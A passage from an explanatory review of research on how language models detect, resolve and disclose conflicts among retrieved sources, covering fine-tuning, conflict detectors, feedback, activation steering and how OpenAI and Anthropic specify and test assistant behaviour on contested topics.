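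For pinpointing conflicts, fine-tuning reached an F1 of 0.745, compared with 0.621 for self-ask prompting. The fine-tuned model had higher recall than precision, so it no longer tended to answer that there was no conflict. It still made many errors, though unclear test items may explain some of them.

Training helped much less with real search results. The workers who labelled QACC had each written a sentence explaining why they trusted one answer over the others. Liu, Ning and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, on 697 questions with these explanations. They also fine-tuned it with three other instructions and tested all four instructions without fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the expected answer on the test questions with conflicting results. The published percentages correspond to 207 such questions.

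| Instruction | Prompt with one solved example | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the search results | 88 (42.5%) | 92 (44.4%) |
| Follow the majority if results conflict | 93 (44.9%) | 92 (44.4%) |
| Find and ignore altered passages | 91 (44.0%) | 79 (38.2%) |
| Explain, then answer | 90 (43.5%) | 98 (47.3%) |

Fine-tuning on explanations beat the best prompt by five questions, which could easily be chance. On a looser measure that credits overlapping words, the "explain, then answer" prompt scored 59.6 both with and without fine-tuning.

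The explanations may also help for reasons that have little to do with conflict. On another set of questions, the explanations raised the fine-tuned model's score by 3 to 3.5 points, whether the researchers had altered none, a quarter or half of the passages. Fine-tuning the model to find altered passages made it worse on QACC. Liu, Ning and colleagues attribute this to the difference between real disagreements on the web and passages with a few swapped names.

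*From Evidence to Judgment* comes closer to testing how a model presents a conflict. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 862 examples of written-out reasoning, in which the model judges each document, names the type of conflict, and then answers or declines to answer. The next table compares three of the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, using three kinds of prompt. The long prompt is the 1,965-word prompt described earlier. In Chain-of-Note, the model first writes a note on each document.

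| Measure and model | Long prompt | Chain-of-thought with examples | Chain-of-Note | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.805 |
| Expected behaviour, Mistral 7B | 0.660 | 0.657 | 0.685 | 0.793 |
| Expected behaviour, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.727 | 0.780 |
| F1 for refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.255 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.926 |
| F1 for refusals, Mistral 7B | 0.352 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.826 |
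| F1 for refusals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.402 | 0 | 0.911 |

The F1 for refusals measures how well a model declines to answer when the documents don't support any answer, as in 128 of the 736 test items. Fine-tuning made a large difference to refusals. With Chain-of-Note, the models declined none of the 128.

Fine-tuning improved expected behaviour, meaning an answer that suits the type of conflict, less evenly. It raised the score by about 0.08 for Llama and 0.11 for Mistral over each model's best prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between fine-tuning and the long prompt was below 0.034, which the researchers treat as noise. A detailed prompt can therefore match training on this measure for a model that already follows instructions well.

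Fine-tuning also made the wording of the prompt matter much less. None of the fine-tuned models' scores varied by more than 0.034 between prompts of 1,965, 195 and 40 words. But for the two models the researchers compared, answers with the written-out reasoning were about ten times as long as those from a version fine-tuned on answers alone. The answers-only version did worse on every measure with the 40-word prompt, so the extra text seems useful.

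### Checking one document at a time

GPT-5.4 Mini provides the clearest sign that an instruction can leave a model's ability unused. When Liu and colleagues had it write reports on contested subjects, detailed rules about hedging and attribution barely lowered the share of contested claims. But when they had it label claims about questions from the same collection, one document at a time, it found 97.5% of the conflicts. The report scores may be unfair to careful attribution, as explained earlier, but they can't be due to the model being unable to recognise these disagreements.

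In the labelling step of ConflictScore, the model processes one document at a time, so it doesn't have to keep track of what other documents say or decide whether a disagreement is worth mentioning. A fixed rule then finds the conflicts. Giving the model all the documents at once would be faster, but Liu and colleagues warn that this often reduces accuracy because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long texts.

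Three models from different companies had similar F1 scores across the whole test. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 both reached 0.94, and GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.93. However, most of the controls were easy. Of the 1,013 claims without a conflict, 934 were paired with one document that supported the claim and two picked at random from other questions, and a model is unlikely to find a contradiction in a page about something else.

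The other 79 controls came from contested questions, and each used real web pages found for the same question. On these, GPT-5.4 Mini raised false alarms 14% of the time, Gemini 16% and Claude Haiku 29%. These rates are a better guide to how the method would work on search results, though the sample is small.

The number of checks is the number of claims multiplied by the number of documents, so a report with 20 claims and 10 sources needs 200 checks. Claude Haiku took about 9.7 seconds per claim in the test. At that pace, a 20-claim report would take more than three minutes, though a developer could run many checks at the same time. Liu and colleagues suggest checking only the most important claims or treating a whole answer as one claim, which requires fewer checks but shows less clearly where the conflict lies.

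### Giving the model a second chance

A detector can also help a model revise its answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in a version with two options per question. They compared three conditions:

1. The model answers with the top ten Google results.
2. The model gets the same results and an instruction to pay attention to the evidence.
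3. The model answers as in the first condition and then checks its answer against each document. It receives a report of any conflicts and answers again.

The table gives the accuracy in each condition. The last two columns cover only questions where the check found a conflict. They show how many wrong first answers the model corrected and how many right ones it changed to wrong ones.

| Model | Search results only | With instruction | After feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
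|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.85% | 86.78% | 88.96% | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.21% | 84.47% | 85.24% | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.60% | 83.87% | 85.03% | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.87% | 82.33% | 83.16% | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

Feedback outperformed the instruction for all four models, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The instruction alone produced between a quarter and two-thirds of the total gain, at a small fraction of the cost.

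Liu and colleagues write that the models changed fewer than 3% of their right answers to wrong ones, but their own results show 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini and 3.8% for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-4.1 mini made one right answer wrong for every two wrong answers it corrected.

The experiment also lacks a condition in which the model answers again without being told about any conflict. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone, since with only two options, changing a wrong answer always makes it right.

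Feedback helped a model correct its answer to a question about the biggest university in the country. The model first chose the University of Phoenix, but after being told that the documents named different universities depending on how they counted students, it switched to the option that the answer depends on the country. On another question, the model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. The feedback then misled it into changing its answer to match several official-looking pages that said chewing was illegal too. Pointing out a conflict doesn't show which side is right, so a model may still adopt the majority answer.

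Rerunning the report-writing experiment with feedback would show whether it also makes a model tell readers about the disagreement.

### Dividing the work into stages

ConflictRAG, a system from Wang, Li and colleagues, checks the retrieved documents for conflicts before the model writes anything. It compares them in pairs, so five documents require ten comparisons. To avoid sending every pair to a language model, the researchers trained a small classifier on 2,400 pairs. GPT-4o mini decides only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7.

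In a test of 5,000 pairs, the classifier handled 73% and GPT-4o mini handled the rest. Compared with using GPT-4o mini on every pair, this cut the cost from $34.00 to $12.80 and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 90.8%. The classifier alone reached 89.2% at almost no cost, so sending the harder pairs to GPT-4o mini added only 1.6 points. Because most pairs don't conflict, all three accuracy figures are higher than they would be on an even mix of conflicting and non-conflicting pairs.

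The researchers compared the whole system with GPT-4o mini given a single prompt to find, classify and resolve the conflicts in one reply. The table gives the share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Test set | Standard retrieval | Single conflict prompt | Staged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2% | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| NQ-Conflict | 53.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| AmbigQA | 46.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |

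The single prompt achieved about 70% of the staged system's improvement over standard retrieval. The remaining difference may be partly due to presentation. When the researchers removed the staged system's notes about conflicts and sources, the share of its answers that the judge marked correct fell by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points. If the other methods gained nothing from their format, the staged system's lead would shrink to between 3.1 and 3.7 points.

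The conflict notes improved transparency far more than correctness, so measuring correctness alone would have missed most of their benefit to the reader. GPT-4o also rated the answers' transparency on a scale from 1 to 5. On NQ-Conflict, the full system scored 4.35, and every other method scored below 2.5. Without the notes, the system's transparency score fell to 1.42, while its correctness fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%.

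The system still relies on an instruction to produce these notes. After the detector runs, GPT-4o mini receives a list of conflicts and a conflict-aware prompt for the final answer. The list gives the model specific conflicts to report, which a general warning can't do.

Instructions can also split the task into steps without a trained detector. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, studied conflicts between written passages and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short statements such as "Colonia Roma, located in, Mexico City". Their two-stage method, XoT, has the model list every plausible answer and explain the support for each, then choose one. On questions that required both sources, with false facts in the graph, GPT-4o scored a relative 20% higher than with a one-step conflict-aware prompt, and Open-Mistral-7B's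 F1 almost tripled.

XoT's first stage produces a list of what Wang, Feng and colleagues called distinct answers, and its second stage keeps only one. A developer who wanted to inform the reader could also show the full list.

MADAM-RAG, a 2025 system whose developers also built the RAMDocs test set, gives each document to a separate agent, and the agents debate the answer. *From Evidence to Judgment* describes this as resolving conflicts while the system is answering, so it requires no training on conflicts. Each agent can present its document's case without seeing the other documents, but the debate requires additional computation. Unequal evidence also remains a problem. If one document is right and four repeat the same error, one agent has to persuade four others, a similar imbalance to the chewing gum example, where several pages contradicted the correct answer.

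### Adding conflict signals to the input

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, supply a model with information about conflict as numbers instead of words. Their method, TCR, calculates three signals for each question and passage:

- Semantic similarity estimates whether the passage is about the same thing as the question.
- Factual consistency estimates whether the facts agree.
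- Self-answerability estimates whether the model could answer from its own knowledge.

The first two signals come from a pair of encoders, programs that turn text into lists of numbers. The researchers trained the encoders on statements from the database Wikidata, each with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement. They trained the semantic encoder to place a contradiction close to the original statement, since both have the same subject, and the factual encoder to place it far away. High similarity with low consistency therefore indicates a conflict.

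A small network converts the three signals into the numerical form the language model uses for words. TCR places the result before the question, along with 20 trained "soft tokens", which act like an instruction but don't correspond to readable text. TCR doesn't change the language model's parameters.

With Llama 3 8B, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for prompting. The test set also came from Wikidata, which probably suited the encoders. For medicine and finance questions, the F1 scores measure the answers rather than conflict detection. TCR scored higher than prompting there too, with 55.8% against 46.7% in medicine and 52.7% against 44.1% in finance.

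The paper's main claim about resisting misleading passages is hard to use because it doesn't match the detailed results. Ye and colleagues report that TCR cut the rate at which such passages override a correct answer, by 29.3 points. In their detailed results for Llama 3 8B, this rate rises from 19.5 with prompting to 61.9 with TCR, although they say lower is better. They mark the highest values as the best, so they may have mislabelled the measure. Even if they did, the six differences between TCR and prompting range from about 37 to 43 points, and none matches the 29.3.

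TCR is "transparent" mainly to its developers, who can read the three signals to see why a model may have relied on a passage. When self-answerability was below 0.3, models replaced their own answer with the passage's about 42% of the time, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7. On 300 questions, the signals agreed fairly well with people's judgements of conflict (a correlation of 0.69). An assistant could use the signals to trigger a warning, but the experiments scored the answers and didn't test whether readers learned of the conflict.

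### Steering a model towards one source

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, change the model's internal state while it processes a question. A language model handles text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in the activations that separates answering from memory and answering from a passage. Their method has four steps:

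1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after reading a false passage, such as "The capital of France is Lyon."
2. Record the activations at the end of each prompt, with and without the passage, and average each group. Choose a layer where the two averages point in the most different directions.
3. Subtract the average with the passage from the average without it. The result is the steering direction, *v*.
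4. When the model reads a new question and passage, change its activations *h* at that layer to *h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the model towards its memory, and a negative α towards the passage. The table shows how often each model gave only the answer from the intended source on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer.

| Model | Memory only: normal → steered | Passage only: normal → steered |
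|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Steering also increased Llama's share of answers from memory when the conflicting evidence was repeated. As the researchers increased the number of conflicting contexts from one to eight, that share fell from 33.7% to 17.1% without steering and from 56.8% to 47.9% with it.

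These gains look large next to those from instructions. In the RECALL experiment, telling models to trust their own knowledge raised accuracy on passages with a false answer by only 2.5 points. But those models often didn't know the answer, whereas Lou and colleagues kept only questions that each model could answer correctly without a passage. Their main comparison is with eight other technical methods of controlling which source a model uses. It doesn't include an instruction to ignore the passage, so we don't know how much of the effect a good prompt could achieve on the same questions.

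Steering reduces accuracy when there is no conflict. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a conflicting passage, steering towards memory reduced accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the data set. Steering towards the passage reduced it to between 85.5% and 91.7%. A developer would therefore want to detect a conflict before steering. The developer would also need access to the model's activations, and companies that offer a model only through an online service don't provide it.

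Someone also has to decide which source the model should follow, because the direction doesn't indicate which one is correct. In a test called RGB, the passages contain deliberately false answers, and the model earns credit for repeating them. Steering Llama towards the passage raised its score on that test from 62% to 82%.

Steering doesn't reliably make a model disclose a conflict either. At intermediate values of α, models sometimes gave both answers. Llama was asked when the first Ninja Turtles came out. As α changed, its answer went from 1999, the date in the passage, to "The first comic was published in 1984, not 1999", and then to 1984 alone. The middle reply gives the reader both dates, but other mixed replies were incoherent, such as one that placed the same novel in both the 15th and the 21st century.

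The scoring gives no credit for an answer that contains both dates, since it counts as neither "memory only" nor "passage only". Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not capture hedging or answers that combine the two sources. To encourage disclosure, the first step of the method would instead need to contrast replies that report a disagreement with replies that leave it out.

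## Deployed assistants: what they are told and what they do

In most of the experiments above, researchers could choose the prompt and the passages. An answer from ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity reflects the combined effects of the company's training, its search system and a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). Companies publish some of what they want their assistants to do, and a few tests show how the assistants behave, but establishing that a particular instruction caused a particular behaviour is much harder.

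### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), two of which are relevant to conflicting sources. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

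A model that can't tell which of two dates is right but gives one without comment falls short on both counts. But values this general don't settle the harder cases. If the model has good reason to think one page got the date wrong, it isn't uncertain, and a plain answer may serve the reader better than an explanation of the mistake.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes closer to Wang and colleagues' argument for letting users choose between answers. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and says the model should instead bring up relevant information and overlooked consequences, and leave the decision to the person. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, so the passage is about people's wishes, and applying it to contradictory web pages is a stretch, though a natural one.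 Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

An earlier version of the Spec, from February 2025, was more specific about omission. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes a new rule in that version against steering users by leaving out key perspectives. Omission was the most common fault that Nachshoni and colleagues found in answers to a plain prompt.

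The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Anthropic's separate rules for facts and opinions

Anthropic's instructions are easier to match to the conflict types used in research. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six behaviours that the company wants from Claude on political topics, and says that the Claude.ai system prompt includes instructions to follow them. Two of these are maintaining factual accuracy and comprehensiveness on any topic, and trying to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test.

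The rule about perspectives is therefore conditional, unlike the short instruction in DebateQA. Claude has to judge whether a consensus exists before deciding whether to present a debate. This judgment is a version of the classification task from Cattan and colleagues, on which Gemini 3.8 Flash still got three queries in ten wrong. A model that misjudges whether a consensus exists can give the wrong kind of answer while trying to follow the instruction.

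None of the six behaviours covers cases where two sources contradict each other on a matter of fact. The rule about accuracy implies that Claude should get the fact right, but it doesn't specify whether Claude should mention the page with the error. Researchers also disagree about this.

Anthropic also trains for this behaviour. In what it calls character training, it rewards the model for replies that match a written list of traits. One trait is to discuss different perspectives on controversial topics without taking sides. Another is that it isn't the model's place to "push humans to challenge their perspectives", and that it should present objective data instead. Telling a user that sources disagree is presenting data, so it fits this trait. But if the user has just quoted one of those sources with approval, it also challenges their view. The trait could conceivably make a model more reluctant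 to mention the disagreement, though Anthropic has published no test of this.

The instructions also don't apply to everyone who uses Claude. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the published prompts apply to the company's website and mobile apps but not to the API, through which other companies build Claude into their products. Those companies can set Claude up to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A customer-service bot built on Claude has the character training but not the instructions about perspectives, unless its developer writes some.

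### What the US government wants to buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to buy only AI models that are "unbiased" and "truth-seeking". Roughly, "truth-seeking" concerns facts and "unbiased" concerns opinions, and a single question can involve both. A civil servant who asks about gun control may need this year's death toll stated without hedging and the arguments over new laws set out from both sides. A model that handled the whole question in one way would either hedge on the death toll or give a single answer on the laws.

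The order applies only to government purchases, but according to The Verge's article *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, its effects are likely to spread to the public versions because adjusting a model's leanings is slow and expensive. That is plausible, but the article notes that Anthropic didn't mention the order when it published its list of behaviours four months later. Anthropic had been training on some of the character traits since early 2024, so the order can't have been the original reason for those traits.

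### Equal treatment and two-sided answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, and they look for more than one-sidedness. OpenAI's tests from October 2025 also covered whether ChatGPT expressed its own political opinions and whether it amplified a user's emotional language. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a news article from the same month, objects that OpenAI never defined bias. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

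Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same kind of request on the same topic from two opposing political positions, such as a request to defend Democratic healthcare policy and another to defend Republican healthcare policy. There were 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the requests included persuasive essays, funny stories, evaluations of evidence and questions about the model's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

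- Even-handedness asks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives asks whether a reply acknowledges the other side, through caveats and words such as "however" or by presenting its arguments.
- Refusals counts the requests that the model declined.

The table gives the first two measures and shows which models had a system prompt during the test. Anthropic reports opposing-perspectives figures for only the four highest-scoring models, so the other two scored no more than 31%.

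| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 31% |

The scores for even-handedness and opposing perspectives measure largely different things. A model that wrote two equally persuasive essays, one for each party, could score 100% on even-handedness without mentioning an opposing argument in either. Gemini had the highest score for even-handedness and one of the two lowest for opposing perspectives. Llama 4 scored much lower than Grok 4 on even-handedness but mentioned opposing views almost as often.

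The second measure matters more for a reader who asks one question and sees one answer, but it is rough. Many of the requests were for one-sided writing, and repeatedly interrupting a persuasive essay to present the other case doesn't improve it, so 46% may be about right or even too high. The measure also counts caveats, which are far less useful than distinct answers tied to their sources. Each reply responded to one short prompt, so the test doesn't show how the assistants handle contradictory search results.

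The graders' consistency is less impressive than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs that both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The six scores average about 90%. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the human exercise had a similar pass rate, people agreed about what is even-handed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The models' judgments matched more often than people's did, but the models may share blind spots.

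Anthropic also corrected the share of replies in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, eleven days after first reporting it. The correction moved the model from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just above them.

Newer Claude models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes that model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to show improvement. The election update gives no new figure for opposing perspectives, where the models had much more room to improve.

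### A search assistant with four pages

The one-sided Perplexity answer on vaccination mentioned earlier shows why a rule about perspectives can fail to address the problem. In Liu and colleagues' account, two of the retrieved pages supported the answer that everyone should get vaccinated and two contradicted it. The better answer they suggest still generally recommends vaccination but mentions exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. All four pages support at least part of that answer.

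The pages could therefore all be right. In Cattan and colleagues' scheme they would probably count as complementary information, because one person can accept both that vaccination is strongly advisable and that some people shouldn't have a particular vaccine. The word "everyone" created the contradiction. An instruction to be accurate and comprehensive fits this case better than one to represent multiple perspectives, which might have made the answer worse by turning a recommendation with exceptions into a debate over whether vaccines are a good idea.

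Liu and colleagues used this single query to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often Perplexity answers this way. The audits of Google's AI Overviews and Tencent's Yuanbao described at the beginning are a better guide to frequency.

An assistant also has to search the web before it can find that pages disagree. For its election update, Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, such as requests for the current list of candidates. Opus 4.7 searched the web in 92% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 95%. In the rest, the models answered from what they had learned in training, which may predate the candidates' announcements. An instruction to flag conflicts could not help in those cases, because the newer information never reached the context. Anthropic measured only whether the models searched, not how they handled conflicting results, such as two different filing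 deadlines.

### Why an audit rarely isolates an instruction

If an auditor asks two assistants the same contested question and only one presents both sides, the better answer could come from the system prompt, from training like Anthropic's, or from a search that happened to return pages from both camps. An outsider usually can't hold any of these constant. Even when a company publishes its prompt, the auditor can't remove it from the company's app and ask again.

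Anthropic's six-model comparison has the same weakness. The two models without a system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, mentioned opposing views least often, but this doesn't show that the prompts made the difference. A random ranking would put those two last one time in fifteen, and they come from different companies than the other four, with different training. Even-handedness doesn't follow the same pattern, since the highest score went to a model without a prompt and the lowest to a model with one.

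The two Claude models provide a better-controlled comparison. Both ran with Anthropic's latest system prompt for Claude.ai and without extended reasoning, yet Opus 4.1 scored 11 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on acknowledging opposing views. This suggests that most of the gap probably comes from the models' training, although the prompt could have raised both scores.

A company can easily measure the effect of its system prompt by running the same model on the same questions with and without it. Anthropic writes that the prompt "can make a substantial difference" to Claude's responses but is "not a foolproof method", which suggests that the company has made this comparison, though it gives no figures in that post. The closest published substitute is the experiment by Nachshoni and colleagues, in which one added instruction made all eight models report more conflicts. However, they supplied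 the passages themselves, and their models didn't also have to follow a consumer app's long list of other instructions.

Memory also makes audits harder. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's revised Spec has a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising from it. An auditor who opens a fresh account has no history, so the audit may not reflect what a long-standing user sees. This could matter especially for contested questions, since *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

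### Whether readers judge better

OpenAI and Anthropic both justify their rules by how they benefit users. OpenAI wants to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose, and Anthropic says that a model which favours certain views fails to help people "form their own judgments". Their reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic's scores can't confirm it, because a model graded the text and no reader had to decide anything. The political study that recorded complaints about false balance did involve readers, but it measured whether they approved of an answer, and people may well approve of an answer that leaves them misinformed.

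A direct test would give some readers an answer with a conflict notice and others the same answer without one, then ask both groups what is true and how sure they are. It would also need questions on which the sources agree. A notice that makes people doubt a mistaken date is useful, but if it makes them doubt correct dates just as much, it has only lowered their trust in the assistant. In the feedback experiment with TruthfulQA, reports of a conflict also led language models to abandon a few right answers. That gives some reason for caution, although the experiment did not test human readers.
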